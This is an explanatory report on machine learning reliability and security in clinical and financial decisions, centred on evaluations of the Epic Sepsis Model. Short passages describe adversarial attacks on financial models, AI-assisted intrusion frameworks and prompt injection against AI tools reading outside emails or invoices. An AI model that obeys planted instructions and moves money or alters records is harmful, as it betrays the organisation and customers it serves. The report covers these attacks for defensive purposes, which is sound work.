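# Reliability and Security Requirements for Machine Learning in Clinical and Financial Decisions

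## Reliability, robustness and security in clinical and financial decisions

Machine learning software uses a statistical model that learns its rules from past examples instead of following rules programmers wrote by hand. Hospitals and financial firms use it mostly for decision support, where its output informs a decision that a person or another system makes. For example, a nurse might check on a patient after getting an alert, or a lender's computer might use a credit score to set an interest rate, perhaps without anyone reading the score. Many wrong outputs do no harm because somebody notices them in time, but a few lead to a death or a large financial loss.

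### Uses in hospitals and finance

The established kind of hospital model uses data already in the electronic health record, such as vital signs and laboratory results, to estimate the probability that a patient will experience a given event. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) calls this predictive AI and lists readmission risk and early disease detection among its applications. A deterioration alert is a predictive model that estimates inpatients' risk and notifies staff when it passes a set level. Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are a familiar example.

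In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported having predictive AI in the health record, up from 66% a year earlier, according to a report by Chang and colleagues for the ASTP, the technology policy office of the US health department. Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025) reports that 92% of the hospitals that used it did so to forecast inpatients' health. Use was higher among urban hospitals (81%) than rural ones (56%), according to Healthcare Dive's coverage of the same federal figures.

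For diagnosis advice, by contrast, a clinician describes a case or lets the software read the record, and gets back suggestions, now often from a large language model, a kind of generative AI that produces text. Good adoption figures for this use are scarce. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 American hospitals had some generative AI in the health record, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, but that counts every use of it. The software vendor IntuitionLabs relays a more recent American Medical Association finding that 81% of physicians reported awareness or use of AI by early 2026, up from 38% in 2023. That figure includes physicians who are aware of AI but don't use it, and it isn't specific to diagnosis either.

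In finance, a credit model estimates the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, and the lender accepts, refuses or prices the loan accordingly. A fraud model scores each payment as it arrives, and the bank lets it through, holds it or blocks it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a worldwide survey, found that 58% of industry respondents had AI for fraud detection at pilot stage or beyond, and 54% had it for credit risk modelling. These figures include pilots, so the share of firms that depend on such models must be lower.

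Trading models forecast prices, choose what to buy and sell, or break a large order into small ones. The latest British evidence is a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 26 October 2026) reports its finding that 86% of UK financial firms use AI of some kind. The share was 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and 58% two years earlier. Firms are cautious about using AI to trade. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times, states that 80% of respondents have deployed AI agents (systems that take actions through tools or accounts), but only 2% give them a high degree of autonomy and fewer than one in ten expect agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the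 whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

That caution applies to agents, but older trading algorithms have sent orders to exchanges for decades with no person approving each one, and much of the rest of finance is heading the same way. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of research on attacks against financial models, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that these models are now often the primary decision-makers, with their output directly blocking transactions, approving credit or rebalancing portfolios. On a ward, a model's output usually goes through a clinician before it affects a patient, but in finance it often goes only through more software before money moves, so an error can repeat thousands of times before anyone looks.

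### Three sources of a wrong output

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its users need under the conditions it was built for. Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. Security has three standard parts. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data, code and model. Integrity means only authorised people can change them. Availability means the system is there when its users need it.

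A failure of reliability, robustness or security can lead to the same wrong output, such as an alert system showing a reassuring score for a ward patient who is getting worse.

The model may be unreliable, either because it was never good at spotting this kind of patient or because its designers trained it towards the wrong target. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for testing such models before use, describes a well-known case of the latter. A widely used American risk score was designed to predict health spending as a stand-in for health need, and it did predict spending. But Black patients with poor access to care had lower spending, so the score steered them away from the extra help they needed.

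A model may also be sound but not robust. Bellibatlu and colleagues list ordinary changes that alter a model's input while the patient stays the same: a laboratory reports in different units, a clerk records a diagnosis under a coarser code, or a programmer writes a slightly different database query. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) describe shortcuts in image models, where a model associates a diagnosis with a non-medical detail that happens to be in the training images. The model classifies well until it processes images without that detail, and staff usually discover the problem only when errors begin.

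Someone may also have interfered with the system. An intruder who lowers the model's stored parameters or edits the patient's recorded blood pressure has violated integrity. If the intruder knocks out the data feed, availability has failed, though the screen may go on showing an old score. A breach of confidentiality causes harm less directly. An attacker with a stolen copy or an imitation of a model can search at leisure for inputs that the real one will misjudge. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks on trading and fraud models in which the attacker builds a surrogate, finds an input that fools it, and then tries that input on the target.

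The nurse sees the same screen in each case, but the remedies differ. A weak model needs retraining, a fragile one needs checks on incoming data, and an intrusion calls for access controls and logs. Robustness and security also overlap, because an attacker can manipulate a model without breaking into any system. Zeng and colleagues point out in their survey that adversaries in finance often work through legitimate channels. A fraudster can make payments that look ordinary, and a company can adjust its reported accounts within plausible limits until a model's decision changes. They sort such attacks into seventeen types, from false labels in training data to invisible characters in text that a language model reads. They acknowledge that researchers have tested many of the defences only on simplified benchmarks, because banks keep their data and systems private.

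### Measuring a model's errors

Most of these models return a score. Someone chooses a threshold, and the system flags every case above it. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. For a given model, lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the system flags more true cases and also more non-cases.

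The person who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right, which neither sensitivity nor specificity measures. That likelihood is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and it depends heavily on how common true cases are. Suppose a bank uses a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% to screen a million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent.

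| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Genuine | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

The PPV is 800 divided by 10,790, or about 7%. For every fraudster it stops, the bank bothers more than twelve honest customers, and it still misses 200 frauds. With *p* for the proportion of true cases, the general formula is:

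PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If fraud were ten times as common, at 1% of payments, the same model would have a PPV of about 45%. For half its flags to be correct at the original fraud rate, while still catching 80% of frauds, the model would need a specificity of about 99.92%. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, is close to useless here because the model scores just under 99%, while a program that never flags anything would score 99.9%.

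The same arithmetic applies on a hospital ward, where few patients have a serious event on any given day. Staff who get a dozen false alarms for each real one tend to stop responding. The opposite danger is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

Developers often summarise a model in one figure, the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold). The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the measure compares one case with one non-case, it does not depend on how rare the event is, so the fraud model has the same AUROC whether its PPV is 7% or 45%.

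The AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of an event, about 10% of them will have it. Halving all of that model's scores would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but the probabilities would be badly wrong. This may not matter much to a fraud team that works down a list from the top, but it matters a good deal to a lender. If a lender expects 2% of a group of borrowers to default and 4% do, it has charged all of them too little, however well it ranked them.

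Bellibatlu and colleagues tried to show how much a single performance figure can leave out. On 99,492 records from American hospitals, changes in how the inputs were encoded had almost no effect on their test model. But its AUROC differed by 0.262 between demographic groups, more than half the difference between chance and a perfect score. Their measure of how many decisions flip when the threshold moves reached 49.1%. They found the same pattern in credit and income data, and with more than one kind of model. The results do not give a failure rate for products in use, because these are research datasets, the hospital records date from 1999 to 2008, and the pass marks are defaults from earlier literature. They do show that a buyer who asks only for the AUROC will not know how the model performs for each group of patients, or how its decisions will change when the hospital adjusts the threshold,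 as hospitals routinely do.

### Dataset shift, detection and containment

Each of these measures describes how a model performs on a particular dataset. Dataset shift is a change between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. Ratti and Zuchowski borrow an example from COVID-19. A model learns to recognise the disease from cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus then mutates, those symptoms become less typical, and the unchanged model performs worse. Users who do not know that the model relies on those symptoms have no reason to expect the decline.

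Shift can come from place as well as time, so researchers call for external validation, which tests a model on data from places or periods that its developers did not use. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth that had performed well in development. On 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, its AUROC was 0.60, so a new hospital would have received a model only a little better than chance at ranking its patients. Refitting the model to local data raised the AUROC to 0.75, so the underlying approach was usable. Changing a questionnaire can also harm performance. The worst threshold result in *RISED* came from a national health survey whose 2024 edition no longer asked about high blood pressure and cholesterol.

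The direct way to detect a failure is to compare predictions with outcomes, but outcomes can be slow to arrive. A loan, for example, may take years to go bad. The comparison can also mislead. If an alert brings a doctor in time and the patient recovers, the alert may be recorded as a false alarm. A lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Zeng and colleagues worry in particular that financial systems feed their own outputs back in as later inputs, which can make a small error persist and grow. Indirect signs of failure appear sooner. A bank can see within minutes that its fraud model has begun to flag five times as many payments as yesterday, even if it does not yet know why.

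Of the American hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% had evaluated it for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after it went live, Healthcare Dive reported. About a fifth were therefore using a model without evaluating or monitoring it after launch. The percentages don't show how good the checks were or what happened after a bad result.

Containment means the limits, shut-offs and fallback procedures that keep a failure from spreading. A firm can have containment without detection, or detection without containment. If a bank's analysts notice a surge in fraud flags but have no authority to switch the model off, the bank goes on blocking its customers' cards. A cap on the total value of a trading program's orders will stop a runaway program even if nobody has understood the fault. The right form of containment depends on what happens when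 the system stops. A trading firm that halts loses some business, whereas a hospital that turns off a deterioration alert loses its warnings, including the correct ones, and needs another way of watching its patients, such as more frequent rounds.

### Product approval and firm supervision

Medical and banking regulators have approached these problems differently. Medical regulators mainly control the product. A manufacturer states what a device is for, gives the regulator evidence that it is safe and works for that purpose, and may sell it once the regulator has agreed. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration, whose device rules cover only some decision software.

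Medicine has long relied on drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Doctors trust them because clinical trials, above all randomised ones, have shown that they help. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that this approach could extend to machine-learning models, and Ratti and Zuchowski develop his argument. Models are opaque in a comparable way, so comparable trials might justify comparable trust. Ratti and Zuchowski treat the comparison as a source of research strategy and do not think it proves that trials will serve as well for software. The childbirth model illustrates one difference. Unlike a tablet, which is the same in every hospital, a model performs differently depending on local patients and record-keeping, and its maker can alter it with an update. American regulators have responded to the problem of updates with change-control plans, in which a manufacturer describes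 future modifications in advance.

In banking, controls apply mainly to the firm. A bank can generally start using a new credit or fraud model without approval, but it needs permission for models that set its own capital requirements. Supervisors expect the bank to manage its model risk, the industry's term for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. This involves knowing which models it runs, having people other than the developers test them, and monitoring them in use. American guidance on bank models and the Bank of England's principles both take this approach. It suits systems that change often, and it covers how an organisation uses a model's output, which product approval tends to miss.

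Its weakness is that it assumes a firm can examine its own models. 凤凰网 reported that in the British survey, 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important came from outside suppliers. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. A supervisor who examines banks one at a time may find that they all rely on the same company, and one faulty update from that company could reach many banks at once.

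### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Attackers have meanwhile become faster. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that security testers wrote for mock attacks and that criminals now run with cheap language models. These programs search exhaustively and learn from failed attempts, but they exploit no new kind of weakness, and the NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. For now, they are also noisy and therefore easy to detect.

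The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework*, dated 13 November 2026, lists hospitals and financial firms among the victims of one such program, ARTEX. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal details of about 67,000 people. A compromise affecting customers of one cloud backup service created a route into more than 2,250 other organisations, reflecting the same kind of dependence on suppliers that the British survey measured. In early December the US cybersecurity agency CISA described the AI-assisted attacks it had handled as "numerous", according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

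Those two campaigns breached confidentiality, but an intruder with an administrator's powers can usually change data as well as copy it, including a model's parameters and input records. The FBI addressed the subject again on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the term an executive order tells US agencies to use for AI). It advised organisations to automate the core steps of containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, because people are too slow to do this by hand, and to have staff review the event afterwards.

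An organisation's own AI tools may be exposed to prompt injection when they read emails or invoices from outside. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text so that a language model follows the attacker's instructions. The FBI advises building any such system so that it cannot make a payment, alter a record or change a setting until a person has validated the action.

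## The Epic Sepsis Model in American hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is a deterioration alert in the electronic health record software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. It scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Sepsis plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment improves survival, so a few hours' warning could save lives. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

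### How version 1 reached hundreds of hospitals

Epic released the first version in 2018. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters. The data came from three health care organisations that Epic did not name. Version 1 is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* that the company had studied hundreds of possible inputs and kept 50. They include laboratory results, vital signs, earlier hospital visits and medication orders.

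The model spread easily because it was part of software that hospitals already used. Epic had 41.3% of the American inpatient market in 2025 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). Hospitals also had reason to want a sepsis alert, because international treatment guidelines strongly recommend screening and federal agencies judge hospitals on how they handle sepsis. Health systems commonly introduce such tools without first checking them on their own patients (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

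Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in a technical description available only to institutions with access to its customer website. Regulators do review some sepsis software. The FDA, for example, has cleared a rival alert from Johns Hopkins University, according to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026). But hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's model before outside researchers had tested it adequately.

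### The 2021 Michigan study and Epic's reply

In June 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model had an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. A flagged patient had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave that figure in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

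Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes. It argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic added that a hospital has to tune the model before using it, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

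The argument about the threshold is weak. Epic recommended a range of 5 to 8, so 6 was an ordinary choice. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed even more. No choice of threshold could have improved the AUROC of 0.63.

The 183 patients are a better argument for the alert, because its purpose is to find people whom clinicians have overlooked. They made up 7% of the patients with sepsis, and the hospital would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find each of them. A hospital with a dedicated team might accept that workload, but a nurse who already has a full ward probably could not.

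### Antibiotic orders as a predictor

Singh suggested two reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. In effect, he said, Epic had built a model to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when.

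The use of antibiotic orders as an input made this worse. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so in past records an order is a strong sign that a sepsis diagnosis will follow. The model learns to raise the score when an order appears, and the alert then goes to the doctor who placed the order. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the diagnosis, which is the label the model is trained to predict, has leaked into the inputs. A model with this flaw scores well on old records but gives clinicians little new information.

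Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's performance depended on clinicians having already recognised sepsis. They calculated the results for 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020 three times, using fewer of the model's predictions each time. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) as signs that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

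| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, which matters most to a clinician, the model ranked patients no better than chance. The blood culture had the largest effect, and when the researchers counted only predictions from before that order, the AUROC was 0.53. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient formally met the criteria, so an evaluation that counts every prediction up to that point gives the model credit for much of the clinicians' own work. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, explained in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be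 cribbing doctors'* (2024) that the health data probably encode, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

Part of the drop occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay, which would make any model do worse. To separate this effect from leakage, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its performance fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By this comparison, lack of data could account for more than half of Epic's drop, and leakage for some or all of the rest.

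Results from Texas fit this account. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits in Houston in 2023, with the threshold again at 6. Within a six-hour window, the model's sensitivity was 14.7% and its PPV was 7.6%. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

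### The 2026 meta-analysis

Patel and colleagues pooled the published tests of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025. Three studies of version 1 of the sepsis model, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval is below Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83.

The number of patients makes this evidence look broader than it is. Nine of the 11 sites come from one study of a single hospital network. The other two come from the Michigan studies described above, which drew on the same hospital over overlapping periods, so the total probably counts some patients twice.

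The AUROC also varied widely across the nine-hospital network, from 0.54 to 0.72, and the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel and colleagues estimated that 99.7% of the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance. The pooled AUROC of 0.65 was therefore no more reliable than Epic's figures for predicting how the model would perform at a particular hospital.

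The accuracy of Epic's performance figures varied by model. Its Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own data. Its end-of-life index had an AUROC of 0.76, well below Epic's figure of 0.89. A buyer could not have known in advance which of the company's figures would prove accurate.

### Version 2 at four health systems

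Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. Epic released version 2 in 2022. The new model combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic now recommended that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it. Epic had also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, according to the same article. These changes address the faults the Michigan researchers identified.

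Hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. In May 2025, Epic reported that 125 organisations were using version 1 and 78 were using version 2, according to Dutta and colleagues. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

The largest test of version 2 appeared in February 2026. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four health systems had trained the model on their own past patients. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the other performance measures at that threshold.

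| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis among encounters analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis encounters excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Median warning before sepsis, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

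Version 2 clearly outperformed version 1, which ran in the background on the same patients and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 also had much less leakage. Its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

A hospital cannot copy its alert threshold from another hospital, because the same score can correspond to a different sensitivity at each. A score of 14 at Michigan corresponded to the same sensitivity as a score of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and staff could not have seen this on the screen.

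Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because these scores vary too much. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a complete blood count, who made up 9.8% to 30.1% of all sepsis encounters. The model gives these patients no reliable warning. If they are counted as missed, the 60% sensitivity falls to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

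### Why a higher AUROC can come with a lower PPV

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four systems, yet a flag there was less likely to be right than a flag at OHSU. The formula for PPV explains this. For 10,000 encounters at each place, the published rates give:

| | OHSU | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 640 | 180 |
| Cases flagged (60%) | 384 | 108 |
| Encounters without sepsis | 9,360 | 9,820 |
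| False alarms | 1,123 (12%) | 393 (4%) |
| PPV | 384 / 1,507 = 25% | 108 / 501 = 22% |

The small differences from the published PPVs of 26% and 20% come from rounding in the specificities. MetroHealth's model produced about a third as many false alarms as OHSU's, but the hospital had fewer than a third as many sepsis cases. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as at OHSU, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 51%.

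A manager deciding whether to use the alert needs to know the total number of alerts as well as these two numbers. MetroHealth would flag 501 encounters in 10,000 and OHSU 1,507, so MetroHealth's nurses would have far fewer alerts to answer despite its lower PPV.

### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers have to define it with rules a computer can apply to records. Dutta and colleagues applied three such definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The hospitals had trained version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model locally, and it stored its scores without showing them to clinicians.

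Sepsis-3, the usual research definition, requires signs of suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) and a rise of at least two points on an organ dysfunction scale. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to measure hospital quality, combines signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

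| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 |

The PPVs are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity. Using different definitions of sepsis, a vendor could correctly report an AUROC of 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same model and patients. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, but its PPV was lower than that of Sepsis-3, partly because fewer patients met its definition.

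The choice of patients has a similar effect. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission to the same hospital, and sepsis was rare among them. Patients with minor problems, such as a sprained ankle, are relatively easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to tell apart, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The mix of patients may also explain some of the difference between the four systems in the February study, because the median stay was about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the model looked best.

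Another weakness of Sepsis-3 as a standard is that it counts a case only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the staff and the model both overlook a septic patient, the records will show no sepsis, and the miss will not lower the model's measured sensitivity. Reported sensitivities may therefore be too high, especially for the patients who most needed the alert.

### Scoring each patient or each prediction

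A patient who stays for a week receives several hundred scores. Most studies reduce these to one per patient, usually the highest, and test whether it crossed the threshold before sepsis began. Clinicians, however, see an alert at a particular moment and need to know whether the patient is likely to develop sepsis soon.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the model by patient and by prediction for 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. They used version 2 without local training and a threshold of 25. Scored by patient, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they looked at each patient every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts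 for every true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the method based on the highest score overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm.

Other teams got better results when they scored every prediction. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours, and the four systems in the February study had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. Local training may explain part of the difference, but method may explain more. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so predicting higher risk on arrival could not improve the model's measured performance. However, all of these studies found a low PPV. Wong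 and colleagues calculated that, over a 12-hour horizon, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so many alarms are false, can make the share of cases in which anybody acts much lower than a model's measured sensitivity. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that doctors ignored version 1's alerts or hospitals turned them off. This contained the problem to some extent, but only at the hospitals where it happened.

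Epic acknowledges the problem but argues that its model compares well with the alternatives. In the interview with Siwicki, Epic's nursing director said that version 1 alerted for 27% fewer patients than SIRS, an older checklist based on signs of inflammation, and found about 10% more of the patients with sepsis. These are the company's own figures, but the comparison is reasonable because a hospital that turns off the model will usually go back to a checklist, which also produces false alarms.

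Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts without making them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, and the mute can then suppress the alert that would have come in time. Wong and colleagues suggest having a nurse screen flagged patients at the bedside or putting them on a watch list, where four to eight flags per true case may be tolerable.

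### Whether patients do better

Only a comparison of care with and without the alert can show whether the model helps patients. A modest AUROC doesn't rule out a benefit, and even an accurate model might change nothing if clinicians already act as quickly as they can.

The best evidence for Epic's model comes from a randomised trial of version 1 in MetroHealth's emergency department. Patients received either usual care or care in which staff could see the alert and a pharmacist was notified automatically. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that, among 598 patients with sepsis, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the usual-care group. The median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 was 24.1 in the alert group and 22.5 in the usual-care group.

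Those are real benefits from a model that had looked nearly useless in Michigan. The trial's setting was probably more favourable. Dutta and colleagues report that Yasir Tarabichi, whom MetroHealth names as the trial's principal investigator, and a colleague later measured version 1's AUROC at 0.77 in a safety-net hospital's emergency department. The pharmacist may also account for much of the improvement, since the trial did not test the alert alone. The trial took place at a single centre and ended early because of its good results, and trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate that benefit.

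The other evidence on Epic's model is weaker and mixed. One hospital found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after it introduced an alert based on the model. Dutta and colleagues warn that this study identified patients from billing codes, and that staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if the alert saves no one. In a Louisiana emergency department, the model barely changed the time to antibiotics, according to The Hospitalist (2022), but that study had just over 200 patients. None of these studies shows how version 2 affects patients.

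Trials of other alerts have also had mixed results. In a Thai hospital, a machine learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes another trial, which turned on a septic shock alert at different sites in random order. The early treatment rate was 39.0% with the alert and 38.9% without it.

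A five-hospital study of the Johns Hopkins alert found mortality 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. But the study did not randomize response times, and the patients who got a quick response may have differed in other ways. Overall, the trials show that an alert can speed up treatment where staff have a clear procedure for answering it, but they do not show that installing one saves lives.

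### Monitoring the model in use

The alert rate is the easiest thing to monitor, since a hospital can count alerts every day. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how alerts from Epic's model jumped in 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. A jump may mean that patients are sicker or that a laboratory feed has failed. A sudden fall deserves the same attention, because it may mean that the model has stopped working rather than that fewer patients are at risk.

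Calibration takes longer to check. The hospital groups patients by score and counts how many in each group later developed sepsis. Version 2 needs this check because its score is not a probability. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When they read the score as a probability, it differed from the observed frequency by an average of five percentage points, which is more than the 2.9% of encounters that involved sepsis. If the share of true cases among patients with scores of 30 to 40, for example, halves within a year, the threshold no longer corresponds to the same risk as when the hospital chose it.

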